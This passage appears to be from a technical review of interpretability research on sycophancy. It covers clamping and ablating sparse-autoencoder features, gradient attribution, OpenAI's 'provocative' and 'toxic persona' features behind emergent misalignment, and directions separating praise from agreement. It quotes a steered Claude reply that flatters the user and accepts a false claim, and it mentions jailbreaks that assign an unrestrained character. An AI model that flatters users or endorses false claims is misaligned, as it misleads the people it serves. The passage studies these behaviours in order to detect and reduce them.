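Clamping one feature therefore amounts to adding a multiple of one direction, and the size of the addition depends on how active the feature already was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest activation anyone has observed for a praise feature is 8. Clamping it at five times the maximum means setting it to 40. On a token where the feature is at 0, this adds 40 times $d$ to the residual stream. On a token where it is already at 3, this adds 37 times $d$. The same formula covers other settings:

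| Clamp | Activation afterwards | Added if the feature was at 0 | Added if the feature was at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × maximum | 40 | 40*d* | 37*d* |
| 1 × maximum | 8 | 8*d* | 5*d* |
| zero (ablation) | 0 | nothing | −3*d* |
| −2 × maximum | −16 | −16*d* | −19*d* |

The last row has no counterpart in ordinary text, where activations are never negative. A negative clamp simply subtracts the direction.

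Some experiments add a fixed amount instead of clamping. Adding 40*d* in both cases would leave the feature at 40 on one token and 43 on the other. The two methods give almost the same result when the feature starts near zero and the push is large, but adding a fixed amount can't ablate a feature whose activation varies from token to token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states that its experiments add displacements and do not set activations, and it would help if every paper on steering stated which method it used. Clamping is still in use, for example in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which adopts it for a comparison with simpler methods.

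Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to a high value at every token position, including those in the user's message. This affected how the later layers processed the user's message as well as how the model generated its reply.

They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum, and found that interesting results typically required values outside the range they had observed. They suspect this is because a feature in ordinary text is active together with several related ones, so raising it alone has to make up for the rest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows how little a change of natural size can do. Adding or subtracting a feature's own maximum changed the first token of the model's answer in 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the task, for features chosen by one method, and in 2% to 7% for features chosen by another. The first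 token is a crude measure, since two replies can begin the same way and end quite differently.

At around 100 times the maximum, Claude produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Part of the reason may be that each later step rescales the vector before using it. If the original vector has a length of 50 and the added one is perpendicular to it with a length of 40, the total length is 64, and rescaling leaves the original part at about 78% of the size it would otherwise have. Adding a vector of length 800, which is 100 times the maximum in this example, leaves it at about 6%.

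### The "Stop and smell the roses" reply

In the test of the praise feature, the user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked what Claude thought of it. Without clamping, Claude replied that the saying was a well-known idiom dating to at least the 1800s. It explained the idiom's meaning and added that it was a good one, even though the user had not invented it.

With the feature clamped at five times its maximum, Claude called the saying brilliant and said it would go down in history. It told the user, "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!"

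This result is evidence that the feature affects behaviour. Templeton and colleagues had named the feature based on lines of film dialogue, and the name correctly predicted the effect of clamping it in a conversation with an assistant, a kind of text absent from the dictionary's training data. Clamping a feature that only detected courtly vocabulary, with no influence on later layers, would not have changed the reply.

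The reply sounds a lot like the courtiers in the feature's top examples, though, and the milder flattery more common in assistants may have a different source.

In the clamped reply, Claude also accepts the user's false claim, referring to "your new saying" and crediting the user with a gift for profound statements. The default reply shows that Claude could identify the saying as old. By Vennemeyer and colleagues' definitions, the clamped reply therefore contains both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement.

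The feature may promote both behaviours, or the prompt may link them, because it is hard to call someone a genius for a saying while pointing out that someone else coined it. Clamping the feature on the user's own words may also have changed how the later layers processed the claim, before Claude had written anything. A prompt that allows one behaviour without the other would be more informative. For example, if a user shares an original poem and mentions in passing that *Hamlet* dates from 1850, a model can gush about the poem and still correct the date.

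Templeton and colleagues show one prompt and one reply with this feature clamped. They give no success rate over a set of prompts and do not say how many prompts or clamp values they tried. Even if they had picked the prompt at random, one success in one trial would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence, while thirty successes in thirty trials would put the rate above 90%. They also did not report ablating the praise feature, so it is unclear whether Claude's unprompted flattery depends on it.

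"Scaling Monosemanticity" says it does not show that any of the features are useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and self-hatred, but they note that this doesn't mean the model would say such things in normal operation. Clamping may force a model to do something its training taught it to resist. The same reasoning applies to praise, except that assistants often overpraise people without any clamping.

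Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Steering worked in basic cases but was fragile, and results depended on the layer, steering strength and context. One success at a single layer and strength is therefore weak evidence of what the same feature will do on the next prompt.

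### Sufficiency and necessity

Increasing a feature's activation tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce flattery. Removing the feature tests whether it is necessary for the flattery a model already produces.

A garden sprinkler illustrates the difference. Turning it on shows that it can wet the lawn, but not that it is why the lawn was wet this morning, because it may have rained overnight. Testing that would mean leaving the sprinkler off and seeing whether the grass is still wet the next day.

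The roses prompt can't show whether the feature is necessary for undeserved praise, because the default reply contained none. If the feature was already at zero on every token, clamping it to zero would change nothing.

Clamping a feature to a large negative value also differs from ablating it. Templeton and colleagues clamped their code-error feature to −5 times its maximum, and Claude then predicted the output of a faulty program as if it had no fault. In the invented example above, ablating a feature whose activation is 3 subtracts 3*d*, but clamping it to −5 times its maximum subtracts 43*d*. A change that large could suppress a behaviour that never depended on the feature.

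Ablating a single feature at its natural strength can have a measurable effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) set features to zero in two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the prompts that activated them most. Each feature's direction pointed towards a coherent group of words, such as variants of "trust". Liu and Deng compared each one with another feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no such group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the first feature changed the model's score for the associated word more. Flattery is harder to test this way because it involves no particular word.

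Even a well-run ablation can miss a feature's role if other features can take over. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found this in Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model. They examined three features associated with philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Subtracting any one of the three directions left answers to unrelated requests intact, but subtracting all three at the same strength turned some recipes and car-repair instructions into templates with placeholder codes in place of content.

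Subtracting five other sets of three features, matched for size, never produced those placeholders, although it damaged the text in other ways. The subtractions were much larger than an ablation would be, so the result is only suggestive. But if several features support praise, ablating them one at a time might make each look irrelevant.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, ablated sycophancy features as a group in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a dictionary that another company had trained on real chat conversations, which avoids one weakness of the Claude dictionaries. To find the features, they had a model rewrite replies at increasing levels of sycophancy and kept the features whose average activation never fell from one level to the next. Some of these features resemble the one in Claude, including one for formal honorifics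 in several languages and one for characters who behave submissively in role-play.

They then clamped the features to zero, kept the reconstruction error, and scored replies to 50 prompts in which users described themselves and their views. A language-model judge checked each reply for three signs of sycophancy, and the score is the share of the three that it found. The average score was 0.33 for the best of five versions of the method and between 0.42 and 0.48 for the other four. It was 0.47 when they ablated features chosen by simply comparing sycophantic and neutral replies.

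The choice of features therefore seems to matter, but the evidence for necessity is incomplete. The results table has no score for the unaltered model, so we can't tell how much sycophancy the ablation removed. The best version's lead may also be partly due to chance, since it was one of five and the scores varied widely between prompts. In the example Bohacek and colleagues present as a success, the model chose option C on a question that offered only A and B, so it avoided endorsing the user's presumed view but didn't give a valid answer.

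### Comparison with directions built from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues also tried steering with the directions they had built from a few example texts without a dictionary. They added multiples of each direction to the model's activations, adjusted the strength by hand, and compared the results with those from clamping the corresponding feature.

The comparison covered seven concepts. For five of them (sycophancy, secrecy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), the feature steered the model usefully and the direction derived from examples did not. For the other two, gender bias and "agreement", both methods worked about equally well.

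Templeton and colleagues chose the seven concepts because feature steering had already succeeded on them, so features could not have lost the comparison, which limits what their apparently clear win on sycophancy shows. The researchers also judged the results by eye and call the comparison qualitative.

A direction built from one or two examples is also a weak baseline, because it includes every accidental difference between the texts, such as old-fashioned vocabulary if the positive example is a courtier's speech. With hundreds of varied pairs, most of these differences would average out. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that most applications allow for more examples, and that methods without features may then work as well or better.

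The result for agreement is intriguing because most sycophancy benchmarks measure something closer to agreement than to praise. The result might mean that a model's tendency to agree is easy to isolate without a dictionary. But the two or three texts may have happened to differ in little besides agreement. Without the texts or the steered replies, we also can't tell whether the model endorsed false claims or merely used agreeable phrases such as "I completely agree".

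### Anthropic's larger test of feature steering

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported the first numbers on how steering affected Claude 3 Sonnet across whole sets of questions. The researchers steered 29 features from the 34M dictionary, most of them about social bias or politics, each with factors between −20 and 20. The post describes steering as adding a constant in the feature's direction, but for the exact method it refers readers to the original paper, which describes clamping. The factors are therefore probably multiples of each feature's maximum.

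Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Accuracy held up reasonably well at feature settings between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that, and the range was much the same for all 29 features. Their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* gives an example in which Claude was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse. With a gender-bias feature at 5, Claude wrote "she" and discussed the history of the profession. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about men going into elementary-school teaching.

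The roses reply used a clamp of 5, at the edge of this range, so the clamp probably had not badly damaged the model. This is an inference from other features, because the sycophantic praise feature comes from a different dictionary and was not among the 29.

Within the usable range, steering often had the effect a feature's name suggests. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. But the pro-life feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it did not appear to be active in text about immigration. A feature about immigrants taking jobs raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

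Turning up the feature for awareness of gender bias also had a strange effect, increasing measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, and notes that a feature's label describes a topic and doesn't determine whether steering will increase or decrease the behaviour. Similarly, a feature that responds to talk about flattery could make a model flatter more, flatter less, or bring up flattery as a topic.

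In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues listed a mismatch between what activates a feature and what the feature does as a possible problem, but said they had seen no evidence of it. By October, Anthropic was reporting such a mismatch as one of its main lessons. The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a reasonable source of hypotheses about steering, but researchers still need to measure steering's effects.

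More encouragingly, turning up either of two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test, and the second did so without lowering accuracy on that test. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), however, summarises the study as a whole as reducing bias at the expense of performance. The two descriptions are compatible because the loss of performance depended on which feature the researchers chose and how far they turned it up.

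Prompting also worked, and it too had side effects. Claude gave anti-abortion answers between about 13% and 83% of the time, depending on which view on abortion it was instructed to hold, but some of these instructions also changed its answers about immigration. Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither method was clearly better.

Three of the 29 features related to agreement or empathy. They were the "yeah, me too" feature and two with descriptions about agreeing and supporting opinions. None of the tests measured whether the model flattered users or adopted their views, so the study provides no direct evidence about sycophancy. Testing these three features on sycophancy prompts would have been an obvious next step.

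### Designing a better test

A better test of a flattery feature would start with a few hundred prompts. Some should be prompts that the model already answers with too much praise, so that ablation is informative. Others should include work that deserves praise, and others should include a false claim unrelated to the work. The researchers should finalize the prompts before looking at any clamped replies.

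They should then run the whole set at many values, including zero, one or two values typical of ordinary replies, and multiples of the maximum up to at least 5, because testing only one value can be badly misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. The unaltered model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its own nature. A moderate upward push reduced this to 34.4%, and a stronger one to zero. Someone who tried only the strongest upward push might have concluded that the feature suppresses disclaimers, but a strong push in the opposite direction also reduced them, to 3.1%.

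If possible, the researchers should also compare clamping the feature on every token with clamping it only on the model's reply. Anthropic mentions that steering the user's words may have confounded its results. If the model accepts the false claim about the roses only when the clamp covers the user's message, the feature affects how the model processes the claim, not only how it phrases the answer.

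Controls are necessary because any large push disturbs the model. One control is to clamp other features, chosen at random from those with similar maximums, by the same amount. Another is to add random directions of the same length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions reduced the variety of words in Qwen's answers by about a third but almost never caused the placeholder text that appeared when the researchers suppressed all three features together (6 of 2,400 answers, compared with 7 of 72). A flattery test should measure how much more the praise increases with the candidate feature than with the controls. A few controls should be features for related things, such as enthusiasm or politeness, since these are the most likely alternative explanations.

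To ablate the candidate feature, the researchers would set it to zero on the prompts where the model overpraises, first alone and then together with its nearest neighbours and any other features active on the flattering passages. They should report the model's scores with and without the ablation, and also ablate control features that were equally active on the same tokens. If praise falls only when the whole group is ablated, the model has several ways of producing it, and no single feature should be called the cause.

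Graders, whether people or models, should not know which condition each reply comes from. They could probably guess at 5 times the maximum, but the more interesting comparisons are at lower values and under ablation, where expectations could easily influence the scores. They should score praise and acceptance of the false claim separately. If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its scores, because general-purpose judges are not very good at telling excessive praise from acceptable praise.

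Graders also need to look for damage to the text, because a drop in flattery means little if the model has stopped writing coherent replies. Automatic checks can miss this damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a moderate upward push, a standard check for loops and very short answers found no faulty text. But only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 from the unaltered model.

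The researchers should run a general test such as MMLU at every clamp value and check that the model still praises good work. If ablating the feature removed compliments for bad poems but also stopped the model from telling a student that a correct proof was correct, the feature would be involved in positive feedback generally, so "flattery" would be the wrong name for it.

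## Ranking features by how much they contribute to an unwanted reply

The tests in the previous section start from a feature that someone has already chosen, but often a researcher has only an unwanted reply and needs to find which of millions of features helped produce it. The direct method is to ablate each active feature in turn and measure how much less likely the reply becomes. Each ablation requires another run of the model, so a 200-token prompt with 300 features active on each token would need 60,000 runs.

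Ranking features by activation needs only one run, but a very active feature may have little influence on the reply. Attribution is a compromise that takes little compute and uses gradients to make a linear estimate of how much each feature contributed to a given output.

### Active features and influential features

Templeton and colleagues compared the attribution and activation rankings on two prompts for Claude 3 Sonnet. One was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model should continue with "sad" rather than "happy". The other asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, with Sacramento as the right answer and Albany as the alternative. They measured the true effects by ablating every active feature on both prompts. Attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with those effects, and activation had a correlation of 0.12. Squared,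 these correlations mean that attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in the effects and activation for about 1%.

On the basketball prompt, the features with the largest effects corresponded to steps in the reasoning: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and the California feature was the 97th. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included three of the ten most active features and eight of the ten that attribution ranked highest. On the other prompt, the most active features included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", which does little to explain how the model arrived at "sad".

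Both examples are short prompts with one-word answers, and Templeton and colleagues call the basketball one somewhat cherry-picked. With a different alternative answer, the method sometimes picked out features for trivia questions in general. A flattering reply is harder to analyze because it is many words long and has no single obvious alternative.

Work on small open models also shows that the features ranked highest by activation do not always have the most influence on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives the example of Gemma 2 9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)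 likewise reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores, which measure how closely activations track a behaviour, makes steering less effective than it could be.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. To find output features in two Gemma 2 models, the researchers strongly increased each feature's activation while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and checked whether words associated with the feature's direction became more likely. Few features scored highly as both types. Input features were mostly in early layers and output features in late ones, while those in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. Claude 3 Sonnet's praise feature comes from a middle layer, but a test based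 on individual words would probably underrate a feature for something as abstract as flattery.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. They were comparing against other researchers' published results. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 with their own unfiltered features to 0.546, and at another layer from 0.387 to 0.470. Choosing features by their effects helped at both layers, but less than twofold.

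### Deriving attribution from the change in log-loss

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) applies attribution to whole replies. The method starts with a prompt and a reply $C$ that the model gave. The log-loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $C$, so a lower loss means a more likely reply.

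Let $a_t$ be the residual-stream vector at token $t$ of the prompt, in a middle layer, and let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. The reading along that direction is $p = a_t \cdot d_i$. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average vector over a large range of prompts, so that the average reading is $\bar{p} = \bar{a}\cdot d_i$. If someone replaced the reading with its average value, the loss would change by

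$$\Delta L = L(\bar{p}) - L(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the loss when the reading is $p$ and the rest of the vector stays the same. A positive change means that $C$ would become less likely, so the feature had been promoting it. Using the average instead of zero means that a feature gets no credit for a level of activity that is present in almost any text.

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for each feature, so the next step is to approximate the loss with a straight line. If the reading changes by a small amount $h$, then $L(p+h) \approx L(p) + h\,L'(p)$. Here $h$ is the average reading minus the actual one, $(\bar{a} - a_t)\cdot d_i$. For the slope, let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, which records how the loss responds to a small change in any direction. Its value along the feature's direction is $g_t\cdot d_i$. Multiplying the slope by the change gives the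 attribution:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big) \approx \Delta L$$

One backward pass through the network produces $g_t$ for every token in the prompt. Scoring each feature then takes only a little arithmetic, so it is practical to score a dictionary of two million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average each feature's result over the prompt's tokens.

A feature scores highly only if its activation is above average and raising it makes the reply more likely. The gradient alone would also pick out features that could produce the reply but were inactive on this prompt. Such features may be useful for steering, but they did not cause the reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using replies that the model itself generated, because text from elsewhere may have other causes.

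They then repeat the calculation for $C'$, a reply to the same prompt without the unwanted behaviour, and subtract. The prompt comes before both replies, so $a_t$ is the same for each and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t-g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

Subtracting removes most of the portion of a feature's score that comes from making any reply on the topic more likely. Averaging over many pairs of replies then reduces the influence of particular wordings.

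The method scores only what happens at the prompt's tokens, so if a flattery feature became active halfway through a reply, its effect on the rest of the reply would not count toward its score. The formula also omits the encoder. In the three-feature dictionary from the first section, a text containing only praise has a reading of −1 along the arithmetic direction even though the arithmetic feature is inactive. OpenAI's score therefore ranks directions rather than features. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied the gradient by the feature's actual activation, with zero activation as the baseline.

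### A worked example

Suppose a user plans to quit their job and live off a betting system. The model answers the same prompt twice, once endorsing the plan and once warning against it. The table gives invented numbers for three features at a single token.

| Feature | Reading above average | Slope, endorsing reply | Attribution, endorsing reply | Slope, warning reply | Attribution, warning reply | Difference |
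|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold action | 4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Employment | 20 | −0.05 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the bold-action feature and the endorsing reply, the attribution is −(−0.3) × 4 = 1.2. Setting the feature to its average would raise that reply's log-loss by about 1.2, cutting its probability to about 30% of what it was. For the warning, the attribution is −(0.1) × 4 = −0.4, so the same change would make the warning about 1.5 times as likely. The two attributions differ by 1.6, so the feature made the endorsement about five times as likely relative to the warning.

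The employment feature is the most active of the three, but it promotes both replies equally because both are about jobs. The flattery feature has the steepest slopes, so clamping it to a high value might well produce an endorsement. But it contributes nothing here because its activation is no higher than average.

### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's actual reading and its average, so it is poor when the response has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but whose slope at 1 is only 0.034. Using the slope at 1 to estimate the effect of removing the input gives about a thirtieth of the true figure. Similarly, a strongly active praise feature might get a low score because the model is already almost certain to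 praise the user, so a small change in the feature has almost no effect.

One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention this option but use the simple version. Attention steps can also level off when nearly all the attention is already on one token. *AtP* (2024) handles this by recalculating the attention weights directly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

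Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the component under study. If $v$ is the change to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the largest part of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^{T}Hv$. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the linear estimate gives a reliability score. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Adding the term back corrects much of the error, and a version that does so in several small steps reduced it by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They have not yet measured how much error a sparse autoencoder's encoder would add.

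Attribution is also less accurate for larger interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* covers four open models, in which attribution closely matched the effect of very small pushes. It also correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of cases where ablation had any effect. For pushes as large as the feature's maximum, the predicted direction was nearly always right. At five times the maximum, the effect differed from the estimate by more than half in most cases.

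The clamp that made Claude praise the inventor of "Stop and smell the roses" was five times the feature's maximum activation, so attribution would predict its effect poorly. Attribution is better suited to shortlisting features to ablate.

### The undesirable-validation study

In OpenAI's earlier method, researchers compared a model before and after a problematic round of training and selected the features whose average activation had changed most. They then steered with each one to see whether it affected the behaviour. This method can miss an influential feature whose activation changed only slightly, and it requires two closely related models, whereas attribution requires only the misbehaving one.

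Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the new method on a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 148 pairs of replies, each with one undesirable and one appropriate reply, from prompts that could lead to either kind. They kept the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a separate, well-behaved one.

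They then steered with every feature in both groups and graded the new replies. They pushed each feature down in the misbehaving model to test whether this reduced undesirable validation, and up in the well-behaved model to test whether this caused it. In both tests, more features in the attribution group had the intended effect, and the group's average effect was larger. The steering results are useful confirmation because they came from new replies, while the attribution scores came from existing ones.

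However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using gradients, because one group of features came from comparing two replies by the same model and the other from comparing two models. Activations on the prompt are identical for both replies, so they could not have distinguished one reply from the other. A closer comparison would have ranked features by how much their activations differed between the two replies.

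### A "provocative" feature at the top of both lists

The second case in the same post concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. The model had learned to give inaccurate health information, and the case used 35 pairs of replies.

The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both cases. It also steered a model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other feature tested, increasing undesirable validation by 40% and broad misalignment by 53%.

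This feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing named "provocative", was not a flattery feature. The words most closely aligned with its direction included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly", "revolt" and "evil". Its top examples were long passages of political argument, and GPT-5 described the text the model wrote under steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary".

Someone searching this dictionary for labels about praise or agreement would probably have missed it. The post does not name the other 99 features in the validation group, so a flattery feature may still have contributed.

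The post also omits facts needed to interpret the 40% figure. It does not name the model, explain how the model came to validate users, or define undesirable validation. We therefore can't tell whether the behaviour was closer to sycophantic agreement or to praise, or whether the model was ever in production. The post gives neither the steering strength nor the rate of undesirable validation before steering.

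If the rate was 5%, a relative increase of 40% would bring it to 7%, while an increase of 40 percentage points would bring it to 45%. Percentage points seem more likely, because in the misalignment case the researchers steered a model that showed no misaligned behaviour to begin with, and a relative increase from zero would be meaningless.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), names its model. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o, then a production model, on incorrect advice or insecure code. They ranked features from a dictionary of 2.1 million, taken from the middle layer, by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered with the top 1,000 and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

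The strongest of the ten ranked only tenth by activation, and six of the others ranked between 249th and 573rd. A cut-off at 100, like the one in the later study, would have excluded those six. This may partly explain why the activation group did worse in that study.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". Its top examples were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering GPT-4o with it made the model answer like a comically evil character. The feature also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that told the model to adopt an unrestrained character. It scored higher on these than on ordinary prompts about 96% of the time. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so their results are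 not evidence about flattery.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked at features whose activation had fallen after the bad training. One was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherent replies below 1% in all the misaligned models. Another feature that helped restore good behaviour responded to supportive advice from peers, including empathetic personal anecdotes. This feature sounds similar to Claude's "yeah, me too" feature, and its effect is a reason to be careful about suppressing features merely because their labels suggest warmth.

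### Style, persona or strong steering

The provocative feature may represent a style that the two behaviours share. Words such as "utterly", "embrace" and "unleash" would suit a reply that eggs a user on or one that rages against humanity. A model pushed towards emphatic language may also leave out the qualifications that would make its reply appropriate. This reading fits the feature's top examples, its associated words and the text it produces. If it is right, the feature should contribute much less to calm validation, such as "Yes, that seems a reasonable conclusion", than to excited validation.

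Another possibility is that the feature represents a character, such as a provocateur who encourages reckless beliefs and says malicious things. This is plausible because a few features in GPT-4o influenced a wide range of behaviour. But the evidence for the toxic persona included its response to prompts that assign the model a character, and the post reports no such test for the provocative feature. Political commentary by many writers is also weaker evidence of a single character than quotations from villains would be. A persona should affect more than tone, so researchers could check whether steering also changes the model's factual accuracy or advice when the wording stays restrained.

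The effects might also come partly from steering too hard. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper on refusal, steering with a random feature brought refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) warns that steering a feature with many close neighbours may activate them too, with unintended effects. In the GPT-4o study, Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent, but the later post does not mention such a limit.

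Strong steering can't explain the whole result. OpenAI's graphs mark the typical range of effects for random features, and the provocative feature had the largest effect of any feature tested. It also ranked first by attribution, which involves no steering. The figures of 40% and 53% may still be too high, because the largest of up to 200 noisy measurements is likely an overestimate.

A shared style is the simplest explanation and best fits the published evidence. However, a persona would usually have its own style, and no published test separates the two. The post also gives no figure for how much undesirable validation fell when the researchers pushed this feature down. Setting the feature to its average on the 148 prompts, without pushing it further, would show how much the model's ordinary validation depended on it.

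## Testing whether praise and agreement have the same internal cause

OpenAI's "provocative" feature promoted two behaviours that look quite different, so praise and agreement could plausibly share a cause too. A feature for sycophantic praise might then also explain why a model endorses false claims. If the causes are separate, ablating that feature could stop the compliments without changing the false endorsements.

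*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is the most direct test of whether praise and agreement have the same internal cause. It uses difference-of-means directions in open models instead of SAE features, so it is only indirect evidence about the praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Three labels and three directions

A direction that separates endorsing false claims from rejecting them might represent deference to the user, or only repetition of the user's answer, which also happens when the user is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore tracked three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement with a correct user, and sycophantic praise.

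The researchers built nine datasets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 rows each, covering arithmetic, which countries cities are in, Spanish vocabulary, size comparisons and general claims. In each dataset, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They introduced the user as a professor, so calling them brilliant for a simple subtraction was plainly excessive. Some replies contained phrases that resemble compliments but aren't flattering, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the praise direction would not just track the form of a compliment. The researchers counted the model as knowing an answer only if it gave that answer in at least 80% of 50 neutral attempts and showed a clear preference for it over any alternative.

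The test then had three steps:

1. At each layer, build a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour from the activations at the end of the replies.
2. Compare the three resulting directions by cosine similarity.
3. Add a multiple of one direction while the model answers new questions, and measure all three behaviours.

If a single mechanism produced all three behaviours, their directions should be similar, and steering along any one of them should also change the other two behaviours.

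### What the directions looked like and what steering did

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10 and were nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of about 0.07, then moved moderately closer again from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B.

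In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions correctly identified only 58% of sycophantic agreements and 49% of genuine ones, and most of the errors confused the two. In the late layers, they identified 93% and 94%. The model therefore seems to represent that a reply agrees with the user in its early layers, and whether the user was right only in later ones.

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three of the five models. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the steered behaviour and for whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

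| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
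| Llama 3.1 8B | genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

In eight of the nine rows, the largest side effect was 2.2 points or less. The exception was praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering along the praise direction changed one of the two kinds of agreement by 7.89 points. Steering along either agreement direction in that model changed the matching kind of agreement by about as much. The effect on praise itself was also by far the largest in the table, so a strong enough push towards praise may affect agreement even when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

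In later layers of Qwen3-30B, removing the sycophantic-agreement directions from the activations reduced detection of that behaviour to chance, while removing the praise directions had no effect on its detection. Steering each behaviour remained selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two.

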